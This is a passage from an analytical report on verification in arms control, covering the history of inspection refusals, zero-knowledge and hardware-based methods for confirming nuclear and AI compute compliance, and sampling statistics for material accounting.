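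| IAEA Additional Protocol | Declared sites and locations; elsewhere, for samples | 24 hours; 2 hours or less on a site already under inspection | No quota; working hours | No vote, except that wide-area sampling needs the board's approval | In force for 144 states and Euratom at the end of 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection | Any facility; an accusation by a member | 12 hours before arrival; access up to 108 hours after it | No quota; 84 hours | 31 of 41 council members, within 12 hours | In force, never used |
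| Open Skies flights | Whole territory; no suspicion needed | 72 hours before arrival; 24 hours from flight plan to take-off | Up to 42 a year over the largest parties; mission ends within 96 hours of arrival | Nobody, though flight safety can limit a route | In force without the United States (left 2020) and Russia (left 2021) |

### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

Gade (2013), who was a chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

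The simplest explanation is that requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. It must reveal some of its intelligence and then wait up to five days while the host prepares. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site breaks the treaty, but inspectors arriving after that delay would find proof at a guilty site only 30 per cent of the time. The chance that they find proof is then 24 per cent. If they find nothing, the government should still be about 74 per cent sure, but everyone else will have heard that the site was clean. The accused will probably demand an inspection in return. This would be awkward for the United States, because its 1998 law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security.

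Members also have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. They can ask another member to clarify a concern, and that member has ten days to reply. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied with questions of its own, and no member went on to request a challenge inspection. When evidence emerged that Syria was still using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, the OPCW set up special fact-finding and investigation teams. The teams attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force without any member requesting a challenge inspection.

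The right to request an inspection may deter violations even if no one uses it. A state that expects inspectors anywhere may not build a large secret production plant, which would be hard to clear in five days, and the lack of requests cannot disprove this. But deterrence does not explain why members openly accused Syria and Russia and still made no request. In those cases, members judged the drawbacks of a request too great, and a state planning a small violation can see that too.

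### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support it, even with changes. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

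The United States argued that the protocol would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets without catching violators. The claim about violators is partly right. A laboratory can grow a weapon from a tiny sample in ordinary fermenters, then sterilise them before inspectors arrive. Vaccine makers use the same equipment, and finding a dangerous microbe in a vaccine laboratory proves little. Chemical inspectors have an easier job because many of the substances they look for have few innocent uses.

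Supporters of the protocol, including America's European allies, expected declarations and visits to make a secret programme harder to run behind a civilian front, though they never claimed that visits would catch every violator. They also had reason to suspect that the American government was protecting more than trade secrets. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment. That project supports both sides of the argument, because it showed how easily a state could hide production and was also the kind of work that other governments would have asked to see.

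Other disputes also threatened the text. Several developing countries wanted looser export controls in return for inspections, and delegations disagreed about whether an investigation should go ahead unless members voted against it or only if they voted for it. The text might have failed even without the American objection, but that objection was decisive. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the United States objected that access would reveal a lot about the host and little about its compliance.

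### North Korea, 1993

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. Samples the agency had taken did not match the country's declaration, and American satellite photographs suggested that the sites held waste from undeclared plutonium work. The agency invoked a clause in the standard safeguards agreement that allows *special inspections*, which go beyond routine ones, when the state's information is inadequate. Only Romania had hosted one before, at its own request.

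North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the agency was acting on American intelligence. The board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which required 90 days' notice. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which, with China abstaining, asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

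North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The Agreed Framework of October 1994 then froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, but put off the disputed inspections until much of the reactor project was complete. The project never got that far. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

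Postponing the inspections was arguably a sensible trade, since the freeze stopped new plutonium production for eight years, while inspecting the waste sites could only have clarified past activity. The postponement also showed other states that refusing a special inspection could lead to negotiations over what they would receive for accepting one.

### Russia and New START, 2022–2026

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, using a clause meant for exceptional cases. It said sanctions over the war in Ukraine had closed airspace to its inspectors and complicated their visas, so only American inspectors could travel. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still come.

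The treaty's commission was due to discuss this in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed the meeting. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was breaking its duty to allow inspections. The department thought Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit through 2022. Three weeks later, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. His new reason was that the West had helped Ukraine attack bases used by Russia's strategic bombers and now wanted to inspect them.

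The United States' only remedy under the treaty was to reduce its own cooperation, so it stopped sharing data, withheld notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia said it would respect the numerical limits, and American satellites could still count silos and submarines, though not the warheads inside a missile. The State Department told Congress in later reports that it could no longer determine that Russia was within the warhead limit. No other agreement has restored the inspections.

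There is some reason to doubt Russia's complaint about flights and visas, because Russia kept refusing after it was offered ways around the problem. But better drafting could have prevented it from making the argument. The annex specified which aircraft inspectors could use but not how they would reach the other country if third countries closed their airspace. The exemption clause also did not stop a host from exempting everything at once.

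### Iran, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were to visit it the next day. Israel attacked on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States joined later. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. The agency estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day of the attack, and it cannot say where that material is now. Enriching it to about 90 per cent would make it usable in a bomb.

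Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. In September 2025, Iran and the agency signed a document in Cairo on resuming cooperation and immediately disagreed about what it meant. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it set out clear procedures for inspections, but Iran's foreign minister said it did not guarantee access (TRT Balkan's *Inspection or no inspection?* (2025)). Tehran declared the document void that November. Iran and the agency disagreed again after a second war, which began in February 2026. Grossi said that an interim peace accord between Iran and the United States gave inspectors access, while Tehran indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)).

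Iran's stated reason is the attacks. Its ambassador to the agency said on 19 November that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would be blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. A few days earlier, a deputy foreign minister had set two conditions: that the war end permanently and that Iran's demands be met. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the demands are addressed to the United States, which the IAEA cannot speak for.

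Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). The obligation comes from the NPT and Iran's basic safeguards agreement. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. In September 2026, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. UN sanctions had already returned a year earlier, so the referral added little to the threat Iran faced.

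Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant that month. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and proposed returning in small steps. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). At the time of writing, Iran has not agreed to any date.

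One of the governments pressing for access, the United States, also bombed the sites, and inspectors' findings could show it what survived. This is an unusually clear example of the danger of exploitation in Coe and Vaynman's model. But Iran would cite the same danger if it had moved its uranium to a secret location. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. That is mildly reassuring about the buildings but gives little information about the uranium.

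### What a refusal shows

A refusal is weak evidence of a violation when honest parties often refuse too, as in the earlier example of A and B. The drafter has some control over how often honest parties refuse. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a party is violating the agreement, and that violators refuse access 90 per cent of the time. If the terms are dangerous enough that honest parties refuse 40 per cent of the time, 18 violators and 32 honest parties will refuse in every 100 cases, so a refusal raises the probability of a violation to only 36 per cent. A government would struggle to justify sanctions against a party that is still probably honest.

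If managed access cuts the refusal rate among honest parties to 5 per cent, only four of them refuse. Violators then account for 18 of the 22 refusals, and the probability that a refusing party is in violation rises to 82 per cent, even though the inspectors have learned nothing new about the site. For a refusal to make violation more likely than not, honest parties must refuse less than 22.5 per cent of the time.

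The calculation assumes that violators refuse just as often under the gentler terms, which may be wrong. If the host can cover so much equipment that a violator feels safe, perhaps only half of violators will refuse. A refusal would then imply a 71 per cent probability of a violation, which is still useful. But violators would make up about 12 per cent of the parties that let inspectors in, up from about 3 per cent when 90 per cent of violators refuse, and inspectors would have to catch them while looking at covered equipment. Shielding helps as long as it protects secrets unrelated to the violation.

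By this reasoning, the three refusals differ in strength as evidence of a violation. North Korea's samples had already made a violation likely. If they had raised the probability to 60 per cent, a refusal under the first set of terms would raise it to 77 per cent. Iran's refusal comes after two bombing campaigns, when perhaps 80 per cent of honest states would also refuse, so it would raise a starting estimate of 20 per cent only to 22. The missing uranium is a much better reason to worry about Iran than the refusal is. Russia closed every site at once and gave political reasons, so its refusal was weak evidence of whether any particular base had too many warheads.

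These percentages are all guesses, and the parties would dispute them. An accused state will always claim that any honest country would have refused, but that claim is harder to make if the state has rejected terms it helped write.

### Drafting for refusal

Iran's two disputed documents suggest that the access clause should specify places and dates and define when delay becomes refusal. Otherwise each side can describe the agreement differently without either being clearly in breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as written, limits delay well, because a host that has not admitted inspectors after 108 hours is plainly in breach.

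An agreement should also give honest parties fewer reasons to refuse. Besides allowing shielding, it should settle visas, flight routes and objections to inspectors before an inspection is requested, and limit how many sites a host can exempt and for how long. None of the texts compared here has good terms for inspections after an attack on the inspected site. A clause could require the host to report within days where its material is and allow a neutral team to check it away from the attacked site, so that the inspection would not show the attackers how much damage they had done.

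A regular quota of visits without a stated reason also helps, because a right that requires an accusation may never be used. Requests were routine under New START, so nobody had to risk their reputation to make one. Inspectors can keep in reserve a right to challenge inspections of undeclared sites, which go ahead unless a vote blocks them.

The hardest term to agree is the consequence. The INF rule that counted an unexplained canister as a missile worked without a vote, while the IAEA's board has to persuade governments that may be protecting the accused. But an automatic penalty also hits honest parties with real reasons to refuse. At 36 per cent, a refusal justifies a demand for other evidence and probably nothing harsher. At 82 per cent, the other parties could reasonably suspend some of the benefits they give the refuser. A clause could follow the same order:

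1. The host gives access within 24 hours of learning the site, and may shield anything on an agreed list of secrets.
2. If shielding leaves the question open, the host has 72 hours to choose from a list of alternatives that inspectors have already tested.
3. If the question is still open, the disputed item counts against the host's limit until the host shows otherwise.
4. The other parties may then suspend matching obligations, unless three-quarters of the members vote against it within a week.

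A host with a real secret can stop at the second step without losing anything. A host that goes past that step has refused every safe way to clear itself, so the other parties can draw a much stronger conclusion from its refusal.

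## Confirming a claim without revealing secrets

A host that covers an object during an inspection still has to answer the inspectors' question about it. One way is to measure the object with an instrument that shows only the answer. For example, a host might say that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. A gamma-ray detector could show whether there is plutonium inside, but its full reading would also reveal details of the weapon. So the two sides might put the detector in a box with two lights on the outside, green for plutonium and red for none.

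### Who handles the box last

Before the box is used on a warhead, the host needs *certification*, the assurance that it is safe and leaks no secrets, and the inspector needs *authentication*, the assurance that it is genuine and its lights show the true result. Either side could check the box by taking it apart, but could also alter it in the process, so the other side would want to check it again. Only the side that handles the box last can be sure of it. That is usually the host, since few governments would let a foreign device go straight from an inspector to a warhead. Authentication therefore tends to be harder than certification.

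If engineers from both sides design the box together from simple parts, each side knows what should be inside and can spot anything extra. But they can't tell from the design alone whether the box in the room was built to match it.

Random choice among duplicates helps each side check equipment the other has built. Suppose the host builds ten boxes for measuring a warhead, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and three others to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the used box because it may have stored secrets, so the inspector needs duplicates to examine. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector will find out. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it a 13 per cent chance that the inspector uses a rigged box and takes home only good ones, but a 53 per cent chance that the inspector takes home at least one rigged box. If the inspector builds the boxes, the host can choose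 at random in the same way.

A seal can show that somebody opened the box between examination and use, but not what they did to it. Some seals have a random pattern, such as glitter set in lacquer, that is very hard to reproduce, so inspectors can use a photograph to check whether the original seal is still in place. After the box is used, and before the host wipes or destroys it, inspectors can also test it again on a sample that both sides know.

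### The INF sensors

The INF Treaty avoided much of the risk of revealing secrets because its inspectors needed only crude measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a launch canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. At Soviet bases, American inspectors could measure the neutrons outside a canister and compare them with measurements from known missiles. The Soviet Union could allow this on a missile it was keeping because a few neutron counts reveal very little about how a warhead works.

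The scanner at the Votkinsk gate used X-rays to measure the missile's second stage. An X-ray image can show more than the stage's length, and the two sides argued about how the scanner should operate. In March 1990, during this dispute, the Soviets sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them.

Both sensors relied on a convenient difference between the banned missile and the permitted one. If the Soviet Union had fitted an SS-20 with a single warhead, the neutron counter might not have distinguished it from the permitted missile, though the scanner at the factory still could have.

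### Information barriers

Sometimes the only measurement that can confirm a claim is secret. An *information barrier* is a device that takes such a measurement and displays only an agreed result, like the box with two lights. A computer inside the device compares the detector's reading with a threshold and then discards the reading.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working together on information barriers in 2007. They wanted to know how a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state was dismantling its weapons. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009 they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons playing the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium, and the teams used a barrier they had developed jointly to confirm that the source was there. The exercise showed that two governments can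 build such a device together and fit it into an inspection. It is weak evidence that the device would be secure if rivals used it, because the players were allies and the container held no real secret.

In an earlier demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a machine with an information barrier measuring an actual classified plutonium component. The Russians could see the lights that indicated the result, but this demonstration involved less cooperation because American laboratories had built the machine.

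In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that information barriers make inspection equipment much more complex, and so harder to certify and authenticate. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya writes that after three decades of trying, arms control researchers have not built mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips.

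### Comparing warheads without recording them

A container with plutonium in it doesn't necessarily hold a warhead. A stricter test compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors already believe is real. An ordinary comparison would need a stored image of that warhead, and the host would strongly object to having one in any machine that inspectors use.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to verify nuclear warheads without revealing their design in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Here the claim is that two objects are the same. The host fires neutrons through an object at an array of detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the detectors would normally record a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes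 the detectors beforehand to the negative of that picture.

For example, if the host preloads one detector with 3,000 counts and the beam adds 7,000 after passing through a genuine warhead, the total is 10,000. Behind a denser part of the warhead, where the beam adds only 2,000, the host preloads 8,000. Every detector ends at about 10,000, which is what the beam would have produced with nothing in the way. The totals typically vary by about 100, the square root of 10,000, because the counts come from random events. The inspector could have predicted this uniform pattern before the test, so it reveals nothing about the warhead except that it matches.

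A fake that adds only 3,500 counts would leave the detector at 6,500. That is 3,500 short, or 35 times the usual variation.

A host that plans to use the fake could preload a detector with 6,500 so that the total comes to 10,000. To prevent this, the inspector waits until the host has prepared all the detectors, then chooses which ones to use on the object under test and which to use on the reference warhead, which the inspector already accepts as genuine.

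| | Detector preloaded with 3,000 | Detector preloaded with 6,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead (adds 7,000) | 10,000 | 13,500 |
| Fake (adds 3,500) | 6,500 | 10,000 |

The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to put the rigged detector behind the fake, a one-in-two chance. Otherwise both totals are badly wrong. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping falls to 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. Preloading both detectors with the same intermediate value, 4,750, also fails because the totals would be 11,750 and 8,250.

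Larger batches work similarly. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a case with one reference warhead and nine fakes, with a matching preload for each. The host avoids any mismatch only if the one honest set of detectors is used on the reference warhead, a chance of 1 in 10. If each mismatch has a 10 per cent chance of passing the test undetected, the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Repeating the test lowers that chance further.

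The detectors are also easier to trust than a computer because they have no electronics for either side to tamper with. They contain tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the inspector counts the bubbles. The inspector chooses which detectors to use and can take the others home to check. Afterwards, the parties can reset some of the used detectors by compressing the bubbles, then test them again.

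Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with blocks of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. They used seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy, and compared the reference pattern with one identical arrangement and four altered ones. They found that they could confirm that an object was practically identical to the reference without learning its shape or composition, and could detect when one was significantly different. But their totals were about 1,200 counts, which vary by roughly 3 per cent, so a small change would be harder to see than in the example. The experiment supports the physics but does not show that an inspector could catch a carefully made fake warhead.

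The method leaks nothing only if the host prepares the detectors accurately and honestly. In the example, a preload that was 2 per cent too high would add 60 counts, less than the random variation in one test. If the host repeated the error in 100 tests, the variation in the average would shrink to about 10 counts and the extra 60 would be detectable. The errors at different positions would then form a faint image of the warhead. The size of the variation could also reveal information. If every preload were exactly 3,000, only the 7,000 counts through the warhead would vary, and the total would vary by about 84 instead of 100. A cheating host leaks more, because a mismatched total shows how the fake differs from the real warhead. Philippe and colleagues suggest that this risk of exposure could deter cheating.

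The inspector also needs a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a missile the inspector chooses, and someone must guard it from then on. If the reference is a fake, other fakes that match it will pass the test.

### Committing to training records

An AI developer's secrets are mostly in files. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and for practical purposes nobody can find another file with that hash or work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore hand over a hash now and prove later that it has not changed the file. With training records, the check would go as follows:

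1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint after each segment of the run and hashes it together with the data and code for that segment.
2. It gives the inspectors the hashes and keeps the files.
3. The inspectors later choose some segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides accept checks those files against the hashes and re-runs the segments.
5. If the results match the checkpoints that the developer committed to, within an agreed margin, the segments pass.

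As with the preloaded detectors, the developer must commit before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose. If it falsified 100 of 1,000 segments, inspectors who re-ran 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching it. If it falsified only one, the chance would be 3 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a long forbidden run than a brief one. Cankaya thinks this is usually enough, because a state that must keep its cheating secret fails if inspectors catch it even once.

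A hash can still reveal a file's contents if the inspector can guess them. A record that reads either "training" or "testing" has only two possible hashes, and the inspector can calculate both. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. The number and timing of the hashes may also reveal how fast a laboratory works.

Cankaya's draft proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic without relying on the developer to write the record. Small devices on the cables hash everything that passes, without interpreting it. The inspectors control the design of these devices, so they can trust them. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so the developer receives exactly what the inspectors receive. The developer can trust the devices too, because it can recalculate the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and would notice if a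 device were sending out secrets.

Tricks with the timing or colour of the light would still be possible, so the developer would receive the signal and resend it with its own equipment. Because this lets the developer alter the signal, another split would send a copy back to the inspectors' device for comparison. Cankaya says all this could in principle use parts already on sale. His paper is a working draft in which he asks experts to point out mistakes, so it is better evidence that a design exists than that the design works.

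Re-running is more developed. Two runs of the same AI model can give slightly different results, partly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised in May, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that overcomes this problem. His work covered only a finished model's answers, and the account lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. Detecting data and code designed to pass a partial re-run is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

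### Attestation by chips

Re-running takes extra computing and a place to do it. With *chip attestation*, the chip supplies the evidence. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with the key. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the approved software. A related technique, *confidential computing*, keeps the data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

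Confidential computing could let an evaluator test a model without the developer revealing its weights or the evaluator revealing its test questions, which might be classified. Scher and Thiergart add that a signed hash could show that the tested model is the one in use.

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many current processors and some AI chips already have these features, but that the features are generally impractical for large-scale training or for running the biggest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. They also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four audit levels is not yet feasible. That level includes surprise visits and destructive testing as well as hardware attestation, so attestation may not be the only obstacle.

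Attestation works only if the inspector trusts the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might have to rely on a key from an American company, which the American government could pressure. Taking duplicates home to examine would help less with chips than with a box of simple parts. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

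A developer could avoid trusting the chip by using a mathematical form of zero-knowledge proof. It would use a hash to commit to a model, then attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Generating such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* says researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models may become possible in the coming years.

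Even then, "zero knowledge" applies only to what the mathematics hides. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposed system of this kind, lists what an observer could still learn, including how much text the model read and wrote, the length of its hidden reasoning, the timing of its output, and when the developer updates the model. The paper notes that commercial AI services already reveal most of this to their customers. That is a fair defence for a company selling access to a chatbot, but a rival state could not buy the same information about a military model.

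### A jointly verified data centre

Someone still has to run the more complicated checks, such as whether a training run used forbidden data. That is the purpose of the jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Cankaya describes how a room like this could work inside the host's own site:

1. The inspectors send in their choice of hashes through a link that carries data only one way.
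2. The developer supplies the matching files, which never leave the site.
3. Each side's own computer checks the files against the hashes, re-runs the work and tests it against the agreed rules.
4. If the two computers agree, the result goes to both sides through a link that removes hidden signals.

This means the two sides do not have to find a computer they both trust, because each needs to trust only its own. The parts that both must be able to inspect are simple, mainly the glass splitters and one-way links that control where data can go.

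If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate. An inspector's computer could be programmed to give a wrong answer whenever the developer's model had a certain feature, so the inspectors would learn about the feature from the disagreement. Each disagreement can leak one bit of information, so Cankaya wants a limit on how many can occur before the parties treat them as suspicious. With a limit of ten a year, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take hundreds of billions of years, but ten well-chosen facts about how a rival trains its models could still be valuable.

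No two rival governments have built such a room. It would have to withstand attacks by the states that use it, which could practise on copies in secret. The parties would also need a way to tell cheating from accidents. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the resulting hash mismatch would look the same as one caused by tampering.

### Filterability

*Filterability* would let the monitored party check what happens to its information. To achieve it, Daley wants a technical body to specify what each method could reveal beyond the compliance claim, and to test how much leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other information. The system should also limit how long anyone keeps the data and give the monitored party evidence of how others handled it. The split fibre in Cankaya's design would provide some of that evidence.

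Repeated questions can reveal a secret even if each answer is only yes or no. Suppose a developer's monthly compute could be at any of 1,000 levels, all equally likely as far as an outsider knows, and ten of them are over the limit. Learning the exact level would give the outsider about 10 bits of information. The answer "under the limit" rules out only ten levels and gives less than 0.02 bits. But if inspectors could choose a new limit each time they asked, ten answers could reveal the exact level. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how many times inspectors can ask them.

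Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measures and reduces such leaks in six bounded verification tasks. He thinks this shows the method is possible, but not that a whole inspection system could achieve filterability against a hostile state. Studying six tasks separately would not show what an intelligence agency could learn by combining the answers.

### Does cryptography remove the trade-off?

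Harack (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. If so, Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off would mostly disappear, at least for AI.

The best argument for this view is that the tools do not have to be perfect. In the worked example with very damaging access (*m* = 4), a deal could survive an inspector that leaked up to about 56 per cent of the collateral information, as long as it reported every breach. A system that leaked only 10 per cent would be well within that limit.

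Cryptography protects only the information that passes through it. Cankaya's system also needs sensors for stray radio and sound signals, continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the building, and people to install and check the cables. Inspectors who do that work will learn about the site and its staff, much as they would at a missile plant. A hash from a known data centre provides no evidence about hidden ones, so states would still have to look for those by other means.

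A computer also has to be able to settle the claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants evidence that an AI-designed drug has the properties its developer claims, which requires a laboratory test. The paper cites earlier work showing limits on how quickly anyone can verify some computations that depend on outside measurements or judgements, even when nothing is secret. A cryptographic check is much better suited to confirming a compute limit than to confirming a promise that a model is safe.

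Cryptography could greatly reduce what developers have to reveal about declared training runs, if the equipment survives serious attempts to break it. It would help much less with finding hidden sites or resolving disputes about safety. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can, under stated assumptions, limit what its own output reveals, but cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

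The boldest claim is the title of a LessWrong post, *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*. Under the earlier assumptions that 20 per cent of parties are violators and 90 per cent of violators refuse, a refusal would make a violation 99 per cent likely only if fewer than about 1 in 440 honest parties refused. An honest government could refuse any of the AI systems described here because nobody has yet shown that these systems keep secrets from a determined state.

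## Checking that what is shown is genuine and complete

A sealed detector with a green light can confirm that one container holds plutonium, but the host may have put a dummy in the next container or hidden more plutonium at a site inspectors don't know about. Even an accurate reading is of little use if it arrives after the host has built a bomb. Inspectors need different checks for each of these problems.

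| Failure | With plutonium | With AI | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False item at a declared site | A dummy replaces a fuel assembly | The operator logs a training run as ordinary customer use | Counts, measurements, seals, logs |
| Undeclared site | A hidden plant | A hidden data centre | Supply and power records, satellites, insiders |
| Correct evidence that arrives too late | Inspectors notice a loss after the state has a weapon | Inspectors find a run after someone has copied the model | Frequent or continuous checks |

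The IAEA distinguishes the *correctness* of a declaration (what it lists is accurate) from its *completeness* (it leaves nothing out). The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary traces the Additional Protocol to a programme begun in 1993 to improve the agency's ability to check both.

### Counting from a known start

Inspectors first need a baseline count they can trust. For AI, that means checking the chips a state reports and then monitoring them. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. The weakness of this approach is chips sold before the count. Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million frontier chips to an owner, and 100,000 chips would be only about 2 per cent of those.

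After the baseline, inspectors keep a running account of the chips. An operator that began the year with 10,000 chips, received 2,000 and scrapped 500 should have 11,500. If inspectors find 11,300, the operator has to explain the missing 200. Inspectors don't have to recount everything at each visit, because an intact seal on a rack shows that nobody has opened the rack since the last one. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists a broken or missing seal and a refusal of access as possible *anomalies*, meaning signs that material may have gone missing.

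Plutonium is harder to account for than chips because a plant must measure it as powder and liquid, and every measurement is slightly wrong. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) explains that the IAEA compares the plant's estimate of missing material with verification measurements. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its yearly balance is typically off by 5 kilograms. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, so it could raise an alarm only when more than about 8.2 kilograms seemed to be missing. If the state stole 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, the chance of an alarm would be only 48 per cent. At a plant four times as large with the same percentage error, the chance would fall to 11 per cent.

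A state can plan its theft so that the missing amount falls within the measurement error. It can also falsify the records so that the account balances, replace missing items with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors therefore have to examine the items as well as the records, and should simultaneously visit plants that could lend material to each other.

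### How many items to inspect

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so they pick items at random. If *d* of *N* declared units violate the agreement and inspectors examine *n* of them, then

detection probability = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* units from *N*. The fraction is the chance that every unit they pick is a good one.

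With 100 declared units of which 5 violate, inspecting 20 gives a 68 per cent chance of catching at least one violation, and inspecting 45 gives 95 per cent. If only one unit violates, those chances fall to 20 and 45 per cent. The share of violating units matters much more than the total number of units. With 1,000 units of which 50 violate, inspecting 57 is enough for a 95 per cent chance.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they examine. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a paper on training safeguards inspectors, separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of identifying it. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they examine, a 68 per cent chance of detection falls to 41 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance falls to 72 per cent. The formula also assumes that inspectors can pick any unit. At North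 Korea's Yongbyon site, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), American and IAEA inspectors could visit only three of the many buildings. Inspectors cannot draw conclusions about the other buildings from a sample taken in three that the host has approved.

Someone also has to choose *d*. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA uses the number of bad items that would give a state a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which it might be able to make a bomb. If each of 100 containers holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, a state must empty four to get 8 kilograms. The agency's 2001 glossary gives 90 per cent as a "high" detection probability and 20 per cent as a "low" one. Inspectors would have to open 44 containers for the first and only 6 for the second. (A state could instead take a little from every container,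 which calls for more precise measurements, not more containers.)

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument that the quantity should be about eight times smaller for both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. One container would then hold more than enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to open 90 of the 100 containers for the same 90 per cent chance of detection.

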